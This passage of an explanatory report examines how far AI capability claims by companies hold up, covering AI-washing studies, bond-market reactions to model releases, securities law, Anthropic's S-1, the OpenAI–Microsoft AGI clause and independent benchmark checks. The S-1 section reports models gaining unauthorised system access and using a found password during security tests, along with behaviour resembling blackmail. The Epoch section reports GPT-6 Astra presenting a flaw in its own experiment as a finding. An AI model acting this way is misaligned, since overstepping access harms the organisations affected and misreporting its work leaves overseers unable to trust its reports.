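Wen and Guo classed 12.4% of company-quarters as washing, but that figure depends heavily on the cutoffs they chose. A company had to be in the top 30% of its industry for talk and in the bottom half for action over the following year. If talk and action were unrelated, about 15% of company-quarters would meet both conditions by chance. The actual figure is slightly lower, so Chinese companies that talked a lot were, if anything, a little more likely than others to act.

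Their action score is also broad, because it combines types of patents, spending on software and other intangible assets, and the pay of technical staff, none of which has to involve AI. Their most interesting finding is that companies with high washing scores had also talked unusually often about blockchain and the metaverse when those were fashionable. There is no sign that these companies went on to build blockchain or metaverse businesses. Some managers apparently follow whatever theme investors like, most recently AI.

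Funds that make frequent trades bought more shares in companies that talked a lot about AI, while long-term institutions sold shares in companies whose action fell short of their talk. Li found a similar difference in the United States, where funds specialising in AI preferred companies with AI staff and tended to discount talk that was not followed by hiring.

### Information or credulity?

When a company's share price rises after it talks about AI, investors may have learned something true. In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues read the AI passages in American annual reports from 2005 to 2018 and sorted them by hand. About 60% described concrete plans. Companies that published such plans for the first time became more valuable relative to their assets, and later spent more on research and filed more patents. Vague mentions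 of AI had no effect on value.

Those investors seem to have judged well at the time, which fits Boyuan Li's finding that companies mostly followed through on their talk before 2019. Investors who learned to trust AI plans in those years may have kept trusting them for too long.

The 9.3% gain from action also has more than one possible explanation. Investors may have been slow to notice AI hiring, which companies seldom announce. Or they may have valued it sensibly at the time and then been surprised by how good AI became. By 2023, hiring machine learning engineers in 2021 looked like a better decision than anyone had reason to expect when it was made.

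Stronger evidence of strategic exaggeration comes from who talks about AI and when. Li compared chief executives whose wealth depended most on the share price with those whose wealth depended least on it. After ChatGPT's release, companies run by the first group increased their AI talk by about 0.9 of a standard deviation more than the others did, while the difference in AI staffing was close to zero. Companies also talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of selling new shares, and investors rewarded that talk roughly seven times as much as at other times. Li found no matching rise in AI staff, which makes it less likely that these companies were simply describing AI projects they were raising money for.

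In an extreme case, the shoe company Allbirds announced vaguely in April 2026 that it would move into AI, and planned to rename itself NewBird AI. Its shares rose by 600%, according to *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge* (Dhanorkar, 2026). Investors had little information about the new business, so the rise is unlikely to have reflected a sober reassessment of its prospects. Some buyers may have understood this and expected to sell to someone more excited. The announcement was not necessarily false, since a shoe company can change its business.

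### Do bond investors believe in transformative AI?

Share prices reflect beliefs about both how much AI will change the economy and which companies will profit. US government bonds aren't directly tied to any AI company, so they are a cleaner test of the first belief. Bond traders also lose money if they are wrong, unlike a chief executive making a public forecast.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, ran an event study on bond yields, the yearly returns that buyers of bonds receive. They define transformative AI as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, including through the risk of human extinction. In a simple version of their model, the yield on a long-term bond, after inflation, is roughly:

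yield = impatience + yearly chance of an extreme outcome + 2 × expected growth − allowance for uncertainty

People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in future, to be dead, or to live in such abundance that savings don't matter. When people want to save less, borrowers have to offer higher yields. Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more when they can't tell how things will turn out. The 2 is an assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

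Investors who began to expect an AI boom or an AI catastrophe should therefore have pushed yields up. Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and found that yields fell. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds and lasted about six weeks. In the economic model, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome.

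They checked that the falls were larger than one would expect around randomly chosen dates, and that no three releases accounted for them. They also used the forecasting website Metaculus to sort the releases. Yields fell clearly only around releases after which its users expected AGI sooner, which suggests that the bond market was responding to news about AI progress.

But lower yields needn't mean that investors expect slower growth. If the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households that save a lot, their demand for safe bonds could push yields down while the economy speeds up. Faster growth could also lower yields by improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right, and they conclude only that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously.

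Even that is uncertain. The 2025 version of their study covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculated that the study's estimates together implied that these releases had left yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. That is a surprisingly large effect, since yields averaged only about 4.25%.

Björkegren then added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the releases of the 24 closed models in the larger sample and rose by about the same amount around those of the 23 open ones. For all 47, the change was close to zero. Yet Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both kinds of release. If bond investors were responding only to news that powerful AI was closer, yields should have moved in the same direction for both.

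Investors may think open models spread the gains from AI more widely, or the release dates may happen to coincide with other news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the AGI forecast forward and those that pushed it back, which conflicts with the later result from Andrews and Farboodi. They got similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, which both release open models. With so few releases, a small change in the sample can change the result.

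## What lawsuits, regulators and contracts reveal

Hiring figures and share prices give only indirect evidence about whether executives believed what they said about AI. Lawsuits can give more direct evidence, because investors whose case survives the early stages can demand a company's internal emails and plans. Contracts are also useful, because companies that tie money to a term such as AGI have a reason to agree on what it means.

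### Which claims American law punishes

Most American shareholder lawsuits rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which prohibits fraud in the sale of securities. Investors must show that a company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the documents a company files when it offers shares to the public. Investors who sue a company under Section 11 don't have to prove intent, so the company can be liable even for an honest mistake.

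Courts mostly ignore puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. A 1995 law gives forecasts their own protection, known as a safe harbor. A company can usually defeat a private lawsuit over a forecast if it labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings of what could go wrong. It can also win if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Many courts treat these as separate defences, so good warnings can protect even a forecast that the speaker didn't believe.

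Statements by Ledgerwell, the invented accounting company, show how the rules work:

| Ledgerwell's statement | Likely result in a private lawsuit |
|---|---|
| "Our AI is revolutionary" | Courts dismiss it as puffery |
| "Our software closes the accounts of fifty firms without human help" | Fraud, if executives know that people do the work |
| "We expect to replace junior accountants within two years", with specific warnings, on an earnings call | The safe harbor protects the company |
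| The same forecast in the documents for its initial public offering | No safe harbor, though specific warnings may still persuade a court |

Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs) from the safe harbor, so a company has less protection for its forecasts when it first sells shares to the public. The safe harbor also doesn't protect companies from enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator.

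In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about offering documents, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts about the opinion's basis made the statement misleading. The law therefore punishes strategic exaggeration much more readily than motivated belief. A chief executive who has seen only her engineers' best demonstrations is safer than one who has also seen the failures, so she has a reason not to ask about failures.

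These rules encourage companies to be vague about what their AI does now and to make their bold claims about the future. This is bad for listeners, who can check only the claims about the present. But without the safe harbor, companies might say very little about their plans and leave out things investors would want to know. The rules also apply to every subject, so they can't explain why executives on earnings calls talk about the future more when the topic is AI.

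### Three cases brought by regulators

In March 2024, the SEC announced its first AI-washing cases, against two small investment advisers. One of them, Delphia, had told clients that it used machine learning on their spending and social media data to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had never used this data to invest. Delphia acknowledged this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims, which makes an honest misunderstanding hard to believe. It paid a penalty of $225,000.

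Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. According to the SEC's January 2025 order, the company at first failed to disclose that another firm owned and ran the speech recognition technology in all the units it had installed. Presto later introduced its own version and claimed it removed the need for people to take orders, but the great majority of orders still required human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances.

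The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, doesn't have to prove that a seller meant to deceive anyone. In April 2025, it accused Workado of advertising a tool as 98% accurate at detecting text written by AI. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general writing, barely better than chance. Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, but the FTC said the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The case also shows that measured accuracy depends on the choice of test, since a detector can do well on academic papers and badly on blog posts. The FTC's order requires Workado to have evidence for any future claims of accuracy.

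All three companies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, so no court tested the regulators' findings. Each claim was about what a product did at the time, so regulators could check it against the product.

### Eighty-seven shareholder lawsuits

Private lawsuits are more common than regulators' cases. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, counts 87 securities class actions over statements about AI from the start of 2021 to March 2026. In a class action, a few investors sue on behalf of many.

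| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related class actions | 14 | 13 | 9 | 23 | 21 | 7 |
| Share of all securities class actions | 7% | 7% | 4% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The number of cases more than doubled in 2024 and then levelled off. The amount companies write about AI has grown much faster. Lawsuits may still catch up, because a complaint typically covers a period of about a year and investors sue after it ends.

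In 37 of the 87 cases, investors alleged AI washing, which, as CRA uses the term, includes hiding a reliance on people or outside technology. In 67, they alleged that the company had misled them about AI-related demand, sales or business results. Investors made both allegations in 27 cases.

Innodata's investors claimed that it advertised AI expertise but supplied only manual labour to companies that did the AI work. Richtech Robotics announced what investors called a partnership with Microsoft, and two days later an article reported that Microsoft denied having one. The most serious case may be iLearningEngines, which lost 99% of its peak value of $2.4 billion and went bankrupt. Federal prosecutors charged its chief executive and finance chief with fraud in April 2026.

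Many of the other cases have little to do with hype about what AI can do. Investors in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, complain that it played down the risk of depending on a single data centre supplier. Reddit's investors accuse it of understating AI's threat to its business by hiding how much traffic it was losing to AI-written answers in Google's search results.

Counts like this can't measure how often companies exaggerate, because they record allegations that may never be proven. CRA doesn't report how many of the cases judges dismissed. Most securities class actions end in dismissal or a settlement, so courts rarely decide whether the disputed statement was false.

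The cases also come mostly from companies whose share price has fallen, because investors need a loss before they can sue. The median company in the count had lost 58% of its peak value by the end of the period in dispute. Suppose Ledgerwell exaggerates in 2027, but a better AI model makes its claims true in 2028 and the shares rise. Nobody sues, so the exaggeration is never counted. An honest company whose shares collapse in a general downturn may well be sued and counted.

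Lawsuits reveal even less about understatement. Someone who sold shares too cheaply because a company hid how good its AI was could sue in principle, but investors rarely bring such cases. The leading developers are also mostly absent from the cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during these years. CRA has a financial interest in such disputes, since it sells expert analysis to both sides and tells them that the cases offer "substantial opportunities".

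### What Anthropic told investors under legal liability

If liability makes people more careful, a company's offering documents should differ from its leaders' speeches. Anthropic filed such a document, an S-1, with the SEC on October 26, 2026. The table compares statements by its leaders with passages on the same subjects in the S-1. The quotations come from *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), except for policy chief Jack Clark's remark, which is from *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026).

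| Subject | In public | In the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI acting alone | Amodei, September 2026: in six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" |
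| Speed of progress | Clark, October 2026: the singularity, when technology outstrips its makers, has already begun | Anthropic may not notice faster progress "until after it has occurred" |

The S-1 passages cover the same dangers without the probabilities or dates. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who takes the danger of extinction seriously, concluded from a close reading that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Anthropic's leaders might privately doubt their own numbers, but a simpler explanation is that lawyers remove any number that an investor could later quote in court.

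Anthropic didn't tone down its ambitions in the same way. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, quotes a Reuters report that, in an earlier draft, the company expected AI to change the world economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet did. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the S-1 is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The company had no safe harbor for these statements, which is some evidence that its leaders believe them, though the claim about the world economy is vague enough to count as puffery.

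Anthropic's spending, like that of Amazon and the other big builders, is better evidence of what it believes than its words are. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has committed about $750 billion to computing, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand.

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous a company thinks its product is, because investors can sue over a risk that the company left out, but rarely over one it included unnecessarily. Journalists nevertheless emphasized the length of this one. Mills reports that it has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering documents, and Ortutay counts 93 pages, compared with 38 for the company's rival SpaceX. The risk section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400 words.

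Warnings about things that have already happened are more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to take administrator control and view someone's personal information. The company also wrote that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Investors often sue companies for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to report these incidents as facts, and inventing them would have been dangerous.

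The S-1 also clarified Anthropic's finances. In September, Gruber accused the company of feeding the press stories that it was profitable, based on accounting methods it wouldn't define, and predicted that it would never put such claims in writing. A month later, it put them in the S-1, alongside less flattering figures. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026 by its own adjusted accounting, but an operating loss of $693 million by the standard method. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly because its rising valuation changed the accounting value of some of its debts.

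Liability doesn't make Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reliable in every respect, and its cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Anthropic (2026) announced the confidential draft in June in a few sentences, as the IPO rules for such notices require, but Amodei and Clark kept making large claims about AI in the months that followed.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the safe harbor covers forecasts on its earnings calls. If legal risk kept dates and numbers out of the S-1, they should start to appear on those calls, with warnings attached.

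### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that tied money to a capability claim. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI licensed it only technology that fell short of AGI. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the new technology.

Microsoft and OpenAI therefore needed a definition of AGI. Their 2019 contract, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This wording closely follows OpenAI's founding charter, but it doesn't specify which work counts, how much better the system must be, or who decides whether a system qualifies.

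The companies later agreed on a criterion that was easier to measure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that their 2023 agreement required systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This criterion measures profit rather than capability. An AI system could do most jobs better than people and still earn little because competitors sold similar systems cheaply. A popular product could also earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs.

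OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration of AGI because it would have been free to sell its best technology elsewhere, while Microsoft stood to lose. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). It generally benefits from high expectations of AI, but here it had a reason to deny that AI had reached AGI. In a February 2025 interview, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called companies declaring their own AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His criticism suited Microsoft's interests, but it was also fair, because there is no agreed test for AGI.

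Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could trigger the clause, TechRadar reported. The companies then agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI (2025) also announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. A declaration would still have ended some of Microsoft's benefits, including its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. These changes left OpenAI with less to gain from stretching the definition of AGI.

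In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what was left of the AGI clause in their contract. OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer had any effect, and Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract supports that reading.

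OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. At OpenAI's November 2026 run rate of about $70 billion, a rough estimate of those payments is up to $14 billion a year before the cap. Under the October 2025 terms, the clause would have stopped OpenAI from owing any more after a verified declaration of AGI.

OpenAI apparently never used the clause, although it would have gained from doing so. It may have thought its models didn't qualify, or it may not have wanted a fight with Microsoft, which supplied much of its computing power. Five months after the clause lost its force, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He may have felt freer to say this because OpenAI no longer had to convince a panel or risk a dispute with Microsoft. But he was also launching a much stronger model, and we can't tell from the timing alone which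 mattered more.

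## Capability claims checked by independent tests

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2025 that a panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, but the panel apparently never had one to judge. Outsiders routinely test narrower capability claims. Some of their results have shown that an announcement was overstated, and others have confirmed announcements that would have been hard to believe a year earlier.

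### How a true score can mislead

Suppose a company called Ledgerwell tests its accounting software on 100 bookkeeping tasks, and the software has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one try. With one try per task, it scores about 20%. If the company allows five independent tries and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the score rises to about 67%, because the chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A client who needs the accounts to be right every month would prefer a stricter rule.

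| Rule for counting a task as solved | Software that succeeds on 20% of tries | Software that succeeds on 80% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 20% | 80% |
| Any of five tries | 67% | 99.97% |
| At least three of five tries | 6% | 94% |
| All five tries | 0.03% | 33% |

These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. If the software always solves the same 20 tasks and never solves the other 80, it scores 20% under every rule.

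Counting a task as solved if any of five tries succeeds is fair when the user can easily tell which answer is right, as a programmer often can by running the code, but misleading when a client would have to check five sets of accounts. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, counts a task as solved only if all five tries succeed. By that rule, Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 57.8% of a set of business tasks, according to Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*. Its average success rate on a single try could be from 58% to 90%, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty.

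The choice of tasks can matter even more. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI had models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. A company could truthfully advertise either number. Models may also do well on a test because they have seen something like it before. The game is almost ten years old, so the researchers also tried its 2026 sequel, which the models knew less about. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is somewhat easier than the original's, so prior knowledge can't explain all of its success. In contrast, Thais describes how researchers traced the good results of BERT, an older language model, on a reasoning test to accidental patterns in the questions that gave away the answers.

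A company also decides which version of a model to test and what software to run it with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, but its chart compared the result with older models tested under less favourable conditions. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, objects only to the comparison. It thinks the adapter is fair, since products like ChatGPT may work the same way. For a test of computer use, OpenAI more helpfully reported time as well as accuracy. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and an earlier model scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, so the newer model didn't get its higher score by working for longer.

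Graders can give credit for parts of a task or only for the whole. AA-Briefcase is a benchmark of office projects that would take people weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met a larger share of the graders' criteria than any other model, but met all of them on 3% of the tasks. Both results can be true because a model that meets each of ten independent criteria 70% of the time will meet all ten about 3% of the time.

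### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the test American lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure roughly matched a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower. The median was about 264 out of 400 in February and 282 in July, while GPT-4 got 298. Martínez kept that score and changed the people he compared it with:

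| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th | – |
| July test takers | 68th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 15th |

His paper places GPT-4 at both the 45th and the 48th percentile among people who passed. He also reproduced its score on the multiple-choice half of the exam, but questioned how the original researchers had marked the essays. They rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. They had mentioned their own percentile only in a footnote, where they said it came from a chart for a recent exam.

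OpenAI's claim was close to true for people who took the exam in February, but few readers would have guessed that this was the comparison group. Calling the percentiles "conservative" made the claim more misleading. GPT-4 still did well after the correction. Even on the lowest estimate, it did almost as well as the typical person who passed, while the previous version of ChatGPT had scored below the 10th percentile. The model is now more than three years old, and doing well on the exam did not show that it could do a lawyer's job.

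### GNoME's new materials

In November 2023, researchers at Google published a paper in *Nature* about GNoME, an AI system that predicts new crystals. They reported 2.2 million new structures, almost 400,000 of which they considered stable, and described an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) drew ten compounds at random from the list of 384,870 stable ones. They recognised each one as based on a crystal structure that chemists already knew. If more than about a quarter of the list had new structures, the chance of drawing none in ten would be less than 5%. But the sample is small, and a quarter of the list would still be almost 100,000 compounds.

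Much of the problem arose because GNoME's calculations describe atoms at absolute zero, where even nearly identical elements, such as zirconium and hafnium, take up separate, orderly positions. At the temperatures chemists work with, such elements almost always mix at random. The list could therefore include an orderly version of a familiar crystal as new. More than 18,000 entries contain radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities, and another 23,500 contain other highly radioactive elements such as plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.

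Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful, but they thought the method was sound and expected some of the 384,870 predicted compounds to be truly new. Part of the disagreement is over the word "material", which they use only for compounds with a demonstrated use, while Google's list consists of predictions.

The critics also had a stake in the question. They had spent decades discovering compounds with the methods that GNoME might replace, and Seshadri was an executive editor of the journal that published their article. But any crystallographer can check their claims by looking up the same ten compounds.

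### FrontierMath and its sponsor

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so sooner, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders couldn't tell from the score whether it had.

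When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. This score and the one OpenAI announced in December could both be accurate, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power and on a different selection of problems. Still, someone who paid for o3 in April because of the December announcement got a weaker model than they expected.

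Progress since then has been so fast that the dispute about o3 no longer affects how capable people should think AI is. On the hardest part of the benchmark, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 released in December 2025 scored 32%, and the best score is now 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page of test results. OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. A model could in principle get such scores by memorising answers. Unsolved research problems have no known answers to leak, so Epoch has also built a benchmark from them, as its staff explain in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*.

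Although OpenAI's funding was a good reason to give the o3 score less weight in December 2024, it didn't justify concluding that AI was making little progress in mathematics.

### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players. Developers often announce when their models reach the top.

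Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

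Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference between the copies was luck. A company that enters many versions can publish its luckiest score. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Scores can vary more when the versions differ in quality. For example, two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also describes simulations, but its figures for them are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

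Companies whose models appear often on the site also collect more of its visitors' questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on this kind of data, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The higher score would reflect real improvement on the test, but it would be of little use to someone choosing a model for other work.

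The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticised and had submitted its own models to the site. The experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless of who funded it, because it rests on two published scores. The paper mainly recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private entries, which would remove the reward for luck.

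### Developers who felt faster

People can be wrong about AI even when describing their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether AI tools were allowed for each task.

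The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had no AI product to sell, so their mistake is a reason for caution about all self-reported gains, including the large ones in Anthropic's staff survey.

Google had found the opposite a year earlier. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 of the company's engineers do one complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. Google sells AI tools, so it had an interest in that result, but both results can be right. METR's programmers already knew their projects very well, so AI may have helped them less.

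METR repeated its study with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI. The margin of error was wide enough to include no change, and newly recruited programmers saved only about 4%. METR warned that both figures were probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back tasks they might have had to do without it. People who still cite the 2025 slowdown as evidence about current models are using a result that METR has since updated.

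### Testing models as if they were employees

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing charts, writing short reports and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the task requirements on average. The researchers considered this a failing grade because an employee would have had to revise or redo the work on every task. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models.

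Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met its standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, although the two were roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did meet Epoch's standard for contractors at analysing a data centre.

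Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough, and staff now use AI for part of that work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test useful, but it makes the average understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. The staff may also have graded strictly because they were judging systems that might replace them.

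Scores on other tests of complete pieces of work are low but rising quickly. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI's work on freelance projects, such as animation or architecture, with that of a paid professional. The best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and on 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the increase came from better software for running the models.

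Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI depends on whether models can do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concluded that, on Epoch's early evidence in October, models couldn't yet automate research.

### Proofs that anyone can check

AI companies' most surprising claims of autumn 2026 were about mathematics, and they were correct. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Anthropic's shares began trading that week, and few companies have ever had more to gain from an announcement.

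Alpöge said that a draft of the proof in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. But *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that he also posted the proof as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and that other mathematicians confirmed within hours that it ran without errors.

A Lean user writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a precise language. A small program at Lean's core then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and the earlier steps, and reports an error if it finds a gap. It applies the same rules to proofs from students and from large companies.

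Most ways to inflate a score don't work when Lean checks the proof. Even if a developer uses a special version of its model, runs it a million times and throws away every failure, the one proof that passes is still valid. Mathematicians only have to check that the theorem as written in Lean is the one they care about and that the author hasn't added an assumption, which is far less work than checking the proof. For example, the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and Lean's main library of mathematics already contains a definition of it.

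OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof needed more care on this point because stating the problem in Lean takes many more definitions than stating the Riemann hypothesis does. The problem is to build a mathematically exact version of a theory that physicists use for the forces inside atoms, and to show a gap between its lowest energy and the next one. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version in November, while the company withheld the 1,147-page written proof.

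Lean can't confirm everything a company says about a proof. Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 had taken 30 hours to produce a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Anyone with the code can check the proof, but not how long it took, how much the computing cost or how much people helped. Announcements of successes also leave out how many problems a model tried and failed to solve, so a reader could accept every proof and still overestimate how often the models succeed.

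Some ordinary marketing claims also held up. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most intelligent model in the world, and this was true on Epoch's index, where it ranked first at launch with 166 points. Its lead over Fable 5.1 was only two points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level with it by late October. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

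### Why other claims are harder to settle

A proof is unusually easy to check because mathematicians agree on what counts as one, and a computer can apply the standard with very little computation. Code is almost as easy to check, since a programmer can run it against a set of tests, though the tests may miss a fault. A chemist may have to spend weeks trying to make one of the crystals GNoME predicted in order to check it. An AI's research plan has to be read by an expert, and another expert may disagree with that expert's judgment.

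Some claims take a long time to test. Thais recalls that in 2017 Jensen Huang said of self-driving cars, "we can realize this vision right now". A short drive can show that a car steers itself, but showing that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, because fatal crashes are so uncommon. Testing claims about productivity requires trials with many people, and developers may replace the model before researchers publish the results.

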